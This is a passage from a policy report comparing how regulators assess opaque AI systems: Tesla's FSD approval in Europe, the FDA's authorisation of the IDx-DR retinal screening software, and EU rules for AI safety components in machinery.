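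The number of times drivers had to intervene would help tell the two cases apart. The regulation requires periodic reports to cover collisions, distance driven, shutdowns by the system and emergency responses to an unresponsive driver, but not interventions by the driver. An authority and a manufacturer can agree to add other items. RDW has changed the reports for FSD from yearly to monthly, but hasn't said whether they include interventions.

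### The confidential file and the nine questions

RDW says it cannot always disclose details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval. Reuters reports in *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* that in April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and said Tesla could provide no more information until the matter was clear. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Authorities in six other European countries also declined to release data.

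Confidentiality is reasonable for the network's design and training data, which competitors could use. It is harder to justify for test conditions and pass rates, and RDW did not explain to Reuters how disclosing these would reveal a secret. Oliver Carsten, a Leeds professor who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to withhold them. Tesla's own evidence file includes pass rates for roundabouts and crossings, which further weakens the case for secrecy.

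The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). Public statements by RDW and Tesla only partly answer them.

| ETSC's question | What RDW or Tesla has said publicly |
|---|---|
| What shows a benefit beyond mandatory systems such as emergency braking? | RDW describes its process but gives no results |
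| How does the car judge that the driver's hands are available? | Sensors monitor this; no details |
| How well does driver monitoring work, for instance if the driver holds a phone? | Tesla gives figures on inattention from its North American monitoring system |
| Did RDW test in other member states? | RDW refers to data from Europe; Tesla names eight countries for its own fleet |
| Did FSD meet the rest of Regulation 171, and did RDW consider the coming amendments? | RDW says the tests followed European regulations |
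| How does RDW monitor cars in use? | Monthly reports, with further investigation or measures if needed |
| How did RDW respond to American investigations into blinded cameras and red lights? | RDW says the American version is not comparable |
| Did RDW test at night? | RDW doesn't mention darkness; Tesla's fixed-route tests included it |
| How did RDW assess overreliance after weeks or months of use? | RDW points to strict monitoring of the driver |

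The last question is the most important one still unanswered, because the Dutch record depends so much on attentive drivers. Tests with professional drivers can't show how an owner behaves after six months of uneventful commuting. RDW could largely answer the question by publishing intervention and warning rates by length of ownership, without disclosing anything about the network.

### The speed margin and the vote

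Other member states have scrutinised the Dutch decision before voting on it. At a committee meeting on 5 May, Nordic officials asked about speeding, winter safety and the name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. Finland's transport agency said FSD often made safer decisions than a person, but questioned whether drivers could take over safely after a sudden mistake. France objected to the speeding and driver monitoring, and announced its own tests in September.

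The version that RDW approved in April let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November RDW approved changes requested by Tesla that cut this margin to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, the maximum fell from 75 to 55 km/h. This shortens the stopping distance from 47 to 27 metres, assuming the same reaction time and braking as for the robotaxi in the pedestrian example. According to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the margin also returns to zero whenever the car starts, drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention come earlier. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

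These changes followed pressure from France, Germany and other countries, so review by several authorities improved on the first approval. Anyone who had read the feature's description could have objected to the speed margin in April, without knowing how the network worked.

The committee may vote on 15 December, after the Commission postponed an earlier meeting (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Twelve states had recognised the Dutch approval by 2 December, but most are small. Germany's transport minister backed EU-wide approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted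 Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026). It has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Jakobi reports that, according to a Commission letter, all parties still considered further technical changes necessary.

If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. If it passes, Article 40 of the same EU law requires the Commission to start adapting the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that this would let a closed committee make a major policy decision without giving outsiders a formal chance to ask questions or comment. An exemption based largely on one authority's confidential assessment could then shape the requirements for every manufacturer.

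## Medical devices: clinical results in place of an explanation

On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA did not require the manufacturer, IDx, to explain individual results. The agency based its decision largely on a published clinical trial with pass marks set in advance, so outsiders can follow it far better than the Dutch approval of Tesla's system.

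### The trial

Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that doctors recommend. IDx-DR lets staff at a primary care clinic do the screening. They take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy, or that the photographs are too poor to assess. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults at ten clinics who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded these images by majority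 vote, without seeing the software's results.

The researchers could compare IDx-DR's results with the readers' grades for 819 participants. The readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and IDx-DR detected 173 of these, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The organisers had recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, and correcting for this gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The pass marks were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

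The software narrowly passed on sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the pass mark. More reassuringly, the software caught every case in the more severe grades. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale, although nobody tested them side by side with IDx-DR.

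The average also excludes 73 people who completed the procedures but lacked either a reference grading or a usable software result. If all the missing gradings had gone against the software, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. About 13% of Black participants were excluded for this reason, compared with 6% of everyone else. The researchers found no significant effect of race on accuracy among the people they analysed, but only 12 of those people were Asian, and perhaps three of the 12 had the disease.

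The share of positive results that are false depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, 65 of 238 positive results were false. In a clinic where one patient in ten has more than mild retinopathy, about half of the positive results would be false.

Abràmoff founded IDx, so the trial was partly the manufacturer's own evidence. But the company had less room to shape the outcome than Tesla did with its European data, because it froze the software before the trial started and people outside the company graded the reference images.

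### What IDx had to document

IDx used the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of low- to moderate-risk devices. The FDA created a category for retinal diagnostic software and attached binding conditions to it, called special controls. The decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, shows how IDx met them.

| Subject | What the special controls require | What IDx supplied |
|---|---|---|
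| Software | Hazard analysis, full technical description including the algorithms, measures against component failures | Ten kinds of software record, including requirements, traceability and unresolved faults |
| Clinical performance | Accuracy under expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals; variation between users and cameras | The trial, and a repeat test in which 24 people went through the procedure ten times each |
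| Users | A training programme and a test of its effect | A four-hour course; a target of usable pictures from 80% of patients, and 96% in the trial |
| Later changes | A protocol that defines which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A protocol under which such changes trigger a new application |
| Labelling | Instructions, warnings and a summary of the clinical results | Use with one camera model only; no screening for other eye diseases; advice for patients without a result |

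These controls cover the system's purpose, development records and limits in use. They also require a description of the algorithms, so the assessor can see something of how the system works. IDx-DR, medicine's best-known approval by trial, is partly open to inspection, more so than a single network that produces a result directly from a photograph. It has separate detectors for the visible signs of retinopathy, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and a second algorithm combines their outputs. Most of the detectors are neural networks, but an assessor can test whether the one for bleeding finds bleeding. According to the FDA's summary, the design analyses features that matter to a retina specialist.

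The agency also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening would give another chance to find a missed case. The repeat test somewhat weakens this argument. IDx-DR gave the same person the same result in 234 of 235 usable attempts, so its errors are probably consistent too, and a second screening helps mainly if the disease has become more visible by then.

Few AI devices go through this much scrutiny. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that the FDA had listed 1,614 authorisations by June 2026. Of these, 96.2% used the 510(k) route, 40 were De Novo grants, and 21 went through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A later retinal detector can use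 IDx-DR as its comparison, but it must still meet the special controls, including the one on clinical data. Many other categories have no such requirement for clinical data.

### What the FDA asks for now

In 2021, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* found no clear demand for transparency or explainability in the rules for medical devices. The FDA has since written down what it would like to see in an application. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January of that year, recommends that a manufacturer document, among other things:

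- the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, how the company trained it, and how it chose the threshold for a positive result
- where the data came from, who labelled them and how, and what kept the test data separate from the development data
- performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for subgroups such as age, sex and ethnicity
- labelling that tells users what the model does, what data it was developed and tested on, and where it is known to perform poorly
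- a plan for detecting and responding to changes in performance once the device is in use

The second item is often called data lineage. It lets an assessor check, for example, whether a photograph of a patient's left eye is in the training set and one of the same patient's right eye is in the test set, which would make the test too easy.

Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management* points out that the word "validation" can cause confusion. In device law, it means showing that the finished product meets users' needs. Machine learning engineers also use it for choosing between candidate models, and results from that stage usually overstate how well a model performs. The FDA asks manufacturers to use the word only in its legal sense.

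The draft does not require an explanation for approval. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* observes that the draft uses permissive language, treating transparency and explainability as "important factors". Such guidance is not binding, even when final.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI, and published a discussion paper for it in August (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as competency-based. The IDx-DR method would be hard to apply to generative devices, because sensitivity and specificity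 suit yes-or-no answers rather than free text.

### Approving updates in advance

The IDx-DR protocol requires a new application for a significant change. When IDx modified the algorithm for version 2.3, it went through a new 510(k) in June 2022 and, according to Innolitics, supported it with a retrospective test on existing data. A company that wanted to retrain its model frequently would spend much of its time on such applications.

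A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again. The agency first proposed such plans for AI in 2019 and issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

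Suppose a company sells a retinal detector approved for camera A and expects to add camera B, which takes sharper pictures. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the detector so that it also works with camera B. Patients, purpose and type of result stay the same. |
| Protocol: data | Training pictures from eight clinics. Test pictures from four other clinics, with 400 diseased patients for each camera. |
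| Protocol: pass marks | Camera B: lower confidence limit for sensitivity at least 85%. Camera A: sensitivity at most 2 percentage points below the current version. The same kind of limits for specificity. |
| Protocol: release | New label with results for both cameras; notice to clinics; the old version stays available. |
| Impact assessment | Main risk: retraining makes the detector worse on camera A. Control: repeat the full test on camera A. |

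The company retrains the model. On camera B it finds 364 of 400 cases, or 91%, with a lower limit of about 88%, which passes. On camera A it finds 345, while the current version found 358. That is a drop in sensitivity of more than three points, so the company may not release the update under the plan. The company adds more pictures from camera A and retrains the model. This time it finds 362 cases on camera B and 356 on camera A. If specificity also passes, the company can release the update to clinics without a new application.

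An assessor should object to two things before authorising this plan. First, the second attempt used the same test patients as the first, and a company that keeps trying will eventually pass by luck, so the protocol should limit the number of attempts or require new patients. Second, with 400 cases, chance alone can move the measured sensitivity by about three points either way, so simply comparing two percentages cannot reliably show whether the two-point limit was met.

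These objections matter more here than in an ordinary application because the FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer then judges each update itself. This resembles the Dutch proposal for AI in cars, under which an audited process would replace a new approval for each model. The medical version is stricter because it fixes the permitted changes and the pass marks in advance.

Uptake has been modest so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 16.7% of 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported such a plan.

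### Whether measured benefit is enough

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI by its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Theories about how a treatment works are often incomplete or wrong, so London prefers careful evidence of accuracy and benefit to an explanation.

Two papers from 2021 argue that the available explanations wouldn't help much anyway. Boris Babic and colleagues objected that common methods produce a simpler account that imitates a model's outputs after the fact, which gives doctors a false sense of understanding. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar point about heatmaps. A highlighted patch of lung shows where the network found something important but not what it found, and doctors tend to assume the network found the right thing. The chest X-ray experiments described earlier,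 in which heatmaps barely helped identify wrong findings, support both papers.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, also distrusts after-the-fact explanations, but she concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. She disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

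In the ventilator study by Jia and colleagues, a neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression. This is limited evidence against Rudin's position because logistic regression is one of the simplest readable models. Photographs are a harder case for her because a single pixel means nothing by itself. IDx-DR's separate lesion detectors are one compromise. Without settling the general dispute, an assessor could ask each manufacturer which readable models it tried and how much less accurate they were, and accept the black box only where the lost accuracy would harm patients.

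Regulators accept a drug with an unknown mechanism because large trials have shown that patients do better on it. Few AI devices have comparable evidence, which weakens the comparison with drugs. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They relied on trial numbers in FDA records and automated literature searches, so they probably missed some trials, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

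IDx-DR is not one of the better cases on this measure, because its trial measured correct diagnoses rather than saved eyesight. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute here because good evidence shows that finding retinopathy early prevents vision loss. Abràmoff and colleagues note that no such evidence exists for glaucoma and many other eye diseases, so even a very accurate detector for those might not benefit anyone.

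Some devices have no clinical results either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices in which 24% had undergone no clinical performance study, and other research in which devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Some of these products may not need a trial. About a quarter of the authorisations that Alshahrani counted are for imaging equipment with built-in AI, such as ultrasound machines and scanners. But London's argument can't justify approving a diagnostic device on equivalence and laboratory tests alone, because it relies on measured benefit in place of an explanation, and in such cases nobody has measured the benefit.

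### New hospitals, cameras and patients

A trial of a detector provides less evidence of how it will perform in another hospital than a drug trial does. The detector's input changes with the camera, the operator and the patients, while a tablet is the same everywhere.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, ten points higher than in the clinics. Novice photographers and stricter reference images each account for part of the difference. The choice of reference can have an even larger effect. In a Dutch diabetes programme, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% against one set of grading criteria and 68% against another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*.

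Worse failures have happened outside the FDA's system. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis warning model made by the records company Epic and used by many American hospitals. An evaluation found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

The FDA dealt with this for IDx-DR mostly by narrowing the operating domain. The authorisation covers one camera model and adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the manufacturer must train operators. These limits don't cover differences between clinics that a label can't easily list, such as how well staff keep the lens clean or how many patients have cataracts.

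A readable model might help, because a doctor could notice that it relies on something peculiar to the original hospital. A local test is more direct but requires many patients. Measuring sensitivity to within about five percentage points takes some 200 people with the disease, which means screening 1,000 if one in five has it. A single clinic would take a long time to screen that many, so the manufacturer or a hospital group would have to pool results.

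When a device works autonomously, missed cases are harder to detect in use than false alarms. A specialist examines patients with a positive result and can identify the false alarms, but patients with a negative result usually go home without a second opinion. The monitoring plan for such a device should therefore include a full examination for a random sample of negative patients. An assessor can check for this without knowing anything about the network.

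### What the FDA sees and what the public sees

The FDA received IDx's hazard analysis, software requirements, traceability records and test protocols. The public can read a decision summary that lists these documents and describes them as sufficient. The summary states that a protocol for changes exists but does not give its thresholds. It also gives two different figures, 40 and 35, for the number of participants who lacked a reference grading. The difference hardly affects the results, but readers cannot tell which figure is correct. For the later versions, Innolitics found no information in the public file on the training data or on who labelled them.

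Even so, IDx-DR's summary is unusually informative. In 2025, researchers scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices authorised up to December 2024 on how many of 17 characteristics of the model and its performance they reported. The average was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. The average rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

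In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 summaries of more recent devices, from 2021 to 2025, for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. They excluded the 586 summaries that contained none and based their published percentages on the remaining 519, which makes disclosure look better than it was. The last column below gives the shares recalculated for all 1,105.

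| Evidence in the public summary | Summaries | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, such as repeat tests | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Performance at other sites or on other equipment | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness, such as results by subgroup | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

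Reporting on fairness rose from 12.8% of the analysed summaries in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while reporting on usability fell by more than half. Later summaries were no more likely than earlier ones to cover at least three of the principles.

These figures measure what was published, not what manufacturers gave the FDA. A device whose public summary omits traceability may still have full traceability records in the agency's files. Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that missing public evidence doesn't prove poor oversight, since the FDA also receives reports it doesn't publish. But a hospital that wants to know whether a detector suits its patients has only the public information. If that includes no results for older women, the hospital can't tell whether the manufacturer never tested the device on them or the results are confidential, and it has to trust the FDA's judgement either way.

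*The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) suggests that longer summaries alone may not help, because a summary can contain plenty of technical and procedural detail but little that outsiders can use to assess fairness. The FDA's draft guidance offers a more useful format, the model card, which is a short standard description of a model. Its appendices include an example card and an example of a public 510(k) summary that contains one. A card listing the number of test patients in each subgroup, the sites and cameras used, and the results for each subgroup would answer most of the hospital's questions without revealing how the network works.

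## Safety components in industrial machinery: what EU law lets an independent assessor open

From 20 January 2027, EU law will require an independent assessment of sensors that stop a robot when someone comes near. Makers of these sensors must rely on tests with dummies, recordings and staged approaches, so an assessor's access to the data and the model matters more than it does for a retinal detector, which can be tested on patients before it goes on sale. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have given the independent assessor, called a notified body, access to the training data and, as a last resort, to the trained model. In July 2026 the EU removed machinery from that part of the Act before it had taken effect, and the replacement rules need not include the same access.

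### A sensor maker's proposal

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) describes how a learned safety component could pass an assessment. Two of its four authors work at ifm electronic, a German sensor manufacturer, and the other two at German universities. The four compared the legal requirements with a kind of safety case they call an efficient assurance argument, but did not build or certify a sensor.

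Besides the loss of traceability, Locherer and colleagues describe a problem with standard tests. An assessor may check a conventional sensor with a fixed test object, such as a black cylinder. If the sensor detects the cylinder, it will probably detect similar objects, but a network might have learned to recognise only the cylinder. They warn that a learning algorithm could memorise a whole catalogue of such tests, so passing them would prove nothing.

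Three approaches have been suggested for the certifier: creating its own representative test data and keeping them secret, supervising the project during development, or approving a set of well-understood models. Secret test data seem the most useful of these, because they don't depend on the manufacturer's account. But they become less useful when reused, since a company that fails and reapplies has learned something about the test.

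For the development process, the team draws mainly on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, the American standard UL 4600 and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 all call for a safety case, but neither the AI Act nor the EU's machinery law mentions one. The team wants each safety requirement turned into a measurable claim about the model, so that an assessor can examine the claims one at a time without retesting the whole system. It also recommends starting with simple models and small networks because an assessor can understand them more easily. The assessor would know something about how the model works without relying on explanation methods.

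After the sale, indicators would monitor whether the claims still hold. One indicator for a person detector could raise an alarm after five missed detections in successive images. At 20 images a second, that takes a quarter of a second, during which someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 40 centimetres. But the detector can't identify its own misses, so the alarm needs a second sensor or a later review of recordings. The paper acknowledges that factories may be unable or unwilling to install the necessary monitoring, and that small manufacturers may struggle with the cost. This is a serious limitation because about 98% of companies in the industry are small or medium-sized.

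### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, lists higher-risk products in two parts. Manufacturers of Part A products always need a notified body. Manufacturers of Part B products may certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that give a legal presumption of conformity.

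Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The law doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term covers models that adapt their parameters during training but not after deployment. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that most machine learning models work this way, so the answer affects most of the AI in machines.

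The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning in use. This fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving". It also fits the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), which exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving", since a network with frozen parameters no longer learns.

The broad reading also covers models that learned only before sale. The recitals justify independent assessment by citing the systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network is also opaque and dependent on data. The exemption describes software programmed only to execute certain automated functions, which doesn't describe a trained network well. The Regulation also prohibits machines from changing their own safety rules during learning if this could create a hazard. Few safety functions that keep learning could comply, so the narrow reading would leave the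 category almost empty. The broad reading therefore seems better, but manufacturers can't yet be sure that authorities will adopt it.

For a sensor that detects people, the dispute probably makes little difference to who does the assessment. Part B separately lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", and no harmonised machinery standard covers AI yet, so the manufacturer would need a notified body anyway. The dispute matters more for a component such as a network that limits a crane's speed in gusty wind. Under the narrow reading, the crane maker might be able to certify the network without a notified body. The network might also fall outside the AI-specific requirements, because the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment.

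Official guidance could settle this. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expected the European Commission's guide to the Regulation in 2026. The consultancy IBF Solutions describes the chapters available so far as drafts that may still change.

### What the manufacturer has to document

Annex IV of the AI Act lists the technical documentation for a high-risk system. The last column of the table gives invented entries for a sensor that stops a palletising robot.

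| Point | What the manufacturer must document | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, version, hardware, connections to other equipment, user interface, instructions | Stops the arm when a person comes within 2 metres; version 3.2 |
| 2(a) | Development steps, including pre-trained models and outside tools | Network pre-trained on street photographs, then trained on factory images |
| 2(b) | General logic, main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises, trade-offs | Training penalises a missed person 50 times as heavily as a false stop |
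| 2(c) | Architecture and computing resources | Detector feeds a conventional stop circuit |
| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data | 400,000 images from 14 halls, two labellers for each |
| 2(e) | Human oversight, including help for users in interpreting outputs | Lamp distinguishes "person detected" from "lens dirty" |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | Retraining for new work clothing |
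| 2(g) | Test data, methods and metrics, with signed and dated reports | 3,000 approaches in each of ten conditions |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Sensor accepts only signed updates |
| 3 | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, input requirements | Less reliable for people lying down in dim light |
| 4 | Why the metrics suit the system | Counts misses per approach, not per image |
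| 5 | Risk management system | Hazard list with the measure against each hazard |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Version 3.2 replaced the camera lens |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | No harmonised machinery standard for AI; list of other standards |
| 8 | EU declaration of conformity | Signed copy |
| 9 | Plan for monitoring the system after sale | Quarterly review of recorded stops |

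The "general logic" in point 2(b) means how the manufacturer designed the system. The annex does not require an explanation of why the network classified a particular picture as it did. Points 2(e) and 3 are about helping users interpret outputs, which is similar to the purpose of the operational explanations that EASA wants for pilots.

The Machinery Regulation has its own documentation list, also called Annex IV. According to Locherer and colleagues, it includes the methods of risk assessment, test results, the safety software or its logic where applicable, and the capabilities and limits of data-driven safety controls. The manufacturer must hand over source code or programming logic if a national authority gives reasons for needing it. A network's source code reveals little, and the law doesn't specify whether "programming logic" includes the trained parameters.

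The Regulation's section on ergonomics comes closest to requiring an explanation. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". A display reading "slowing down: person on the left" could satisfy this without revealing anything about how the network recognises people.

### From the documents to the trained model

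Annex VII of the AI Act sets out what a notified body may examine beyond the manufacturer's file. It allows access in stages:

1. The body examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant and necessary for its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
3. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself.
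4. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it may make a reasoned request for the trained model and its parameters. Trade secret and intellectual property law still applies.

If the system fails because of its training data, the manufacturer has to retrain it before applying again.

With the palletising robot, an assessor would first read that the images came from 14 halls. The assessor might then find in the data that 12 of the halls had the same lighting, or that images from one shift appear in both the training and test sets. In the third stage, the assessor could have people in grey overalls approach the robot from behind a pallet.

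Leaving the model until last restricts an assessor less than it seems to. An assessor would learn more from running the model on thousands of edited pictures than from its parameters, because tools for reading a network's internals have done poorly in tests. Such testing is slower with a physical sensor, but possible if the manufacturer provides a way to feed in recorded images. Access to the data matters more, because a description of a data set can omit the flaw that an assessor needs to find.

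### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems therefore apply to machinery only through the Machinery Regulation, rather than directly as they do for products in Section A.

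| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including independent assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk rules for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for products still in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices; latest date for the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

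The purpose was to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that Parliament or the Council can block. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its articles on quality management, monitoring and incident reports. Most of the contents of Annex IV should therefore carry over.

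The AI Act's stepped access probably won't carry over to machinery, because it comes from Article 43 and Annex VII, and neither is on the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. The Commission's new power also covers only the health and safety requirements for machines, not the procedure for assessing them. However, the Omnibus requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, which gives the Commission a reason to look for another solution.

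Without the stepped access, a notified body has the ordinary powers of machinery law. In the usual procedure, it examines the documentation and a sample of the product. It can refuse a certificate until it has seen enough evidence, so in practice it can still ask for the training data. But a body that depends on the manufacturer's fees would find it easier to insist on seeing the data if it had a legal right to it.

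EUROGIP reads the change as reorganising duties rather than abolishing them, but adds that the effect depends on the delegated acts. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, by two trade union officials (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), is more critical. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

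The existing text of the Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data on their safety software's decisions, and these data must be kept for a year. A log of software versions must cover five years. But the records serve only to show conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this provision doesn't give the forklift driver or a safety representative access to them. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails, the one-year requirement wouldn't apply to machines with frozen models.

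Ståhl and Romani also object to further narrowing the term "safety component". Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience or efficiency don't count. A manufacturer could therefore describe a camera as a way to avoid unnecessary stops, even if workers in the hall rely on it for safety. An assessor or authority should check what would happen if the camera failed, regardless of how the manufacturer describes it.

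Certificates issued early create another gap. Under the notified bodies' agreed guidance, a type-examination certificate lasts up to five years from issue, even if the manufacturer can't use it until January 2027. One issued in December 2026 could run until December 2031, more than three years after the AI requirements are due to apply. Whether it stays valid that long will depend on the transitional rules.

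### Which standards a manufacturer can use

In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. Until such standards exist, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to gain the same presumption of conformity. The AI Act standards are also late, which the Omnibus gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

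The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps readers decide which parts of the existing standards still work. It first sorts uses of AI by their connection to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example from the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Camera that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | Network that checks the stop circuit for faults |
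| B1 and B2 | Used only in development; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not | Tool that helps write the stop software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Camera that slows the arm early, while a laser scanner does the stopping |
| D | Separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function | Camera that counts pallets |

The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards, as a small decision tree might if a reviewer can read every branch. Class II can't fully meet them, but the manufacturer can identify other methods that achieve the necessary properties. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The order of preference that IET passes on to engineers follows these three classes.

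An image classifier that triggers the stop would be at level A1 and, at best, in Class II. Its manufacturer has to justify each substitute method, such as a data audit that replaces part of the code review. If the classifier belongs in Class III, a runtime guard can trigger the stop instead, which moves the classifier to level C. The classifier's errors still matter there, because if the camera fails to slow the arm down, the scanner will have to intervene more often. A scanner that fails once in 1,000 demands will have ten times as many failures a year if it faces ten times as many demands.

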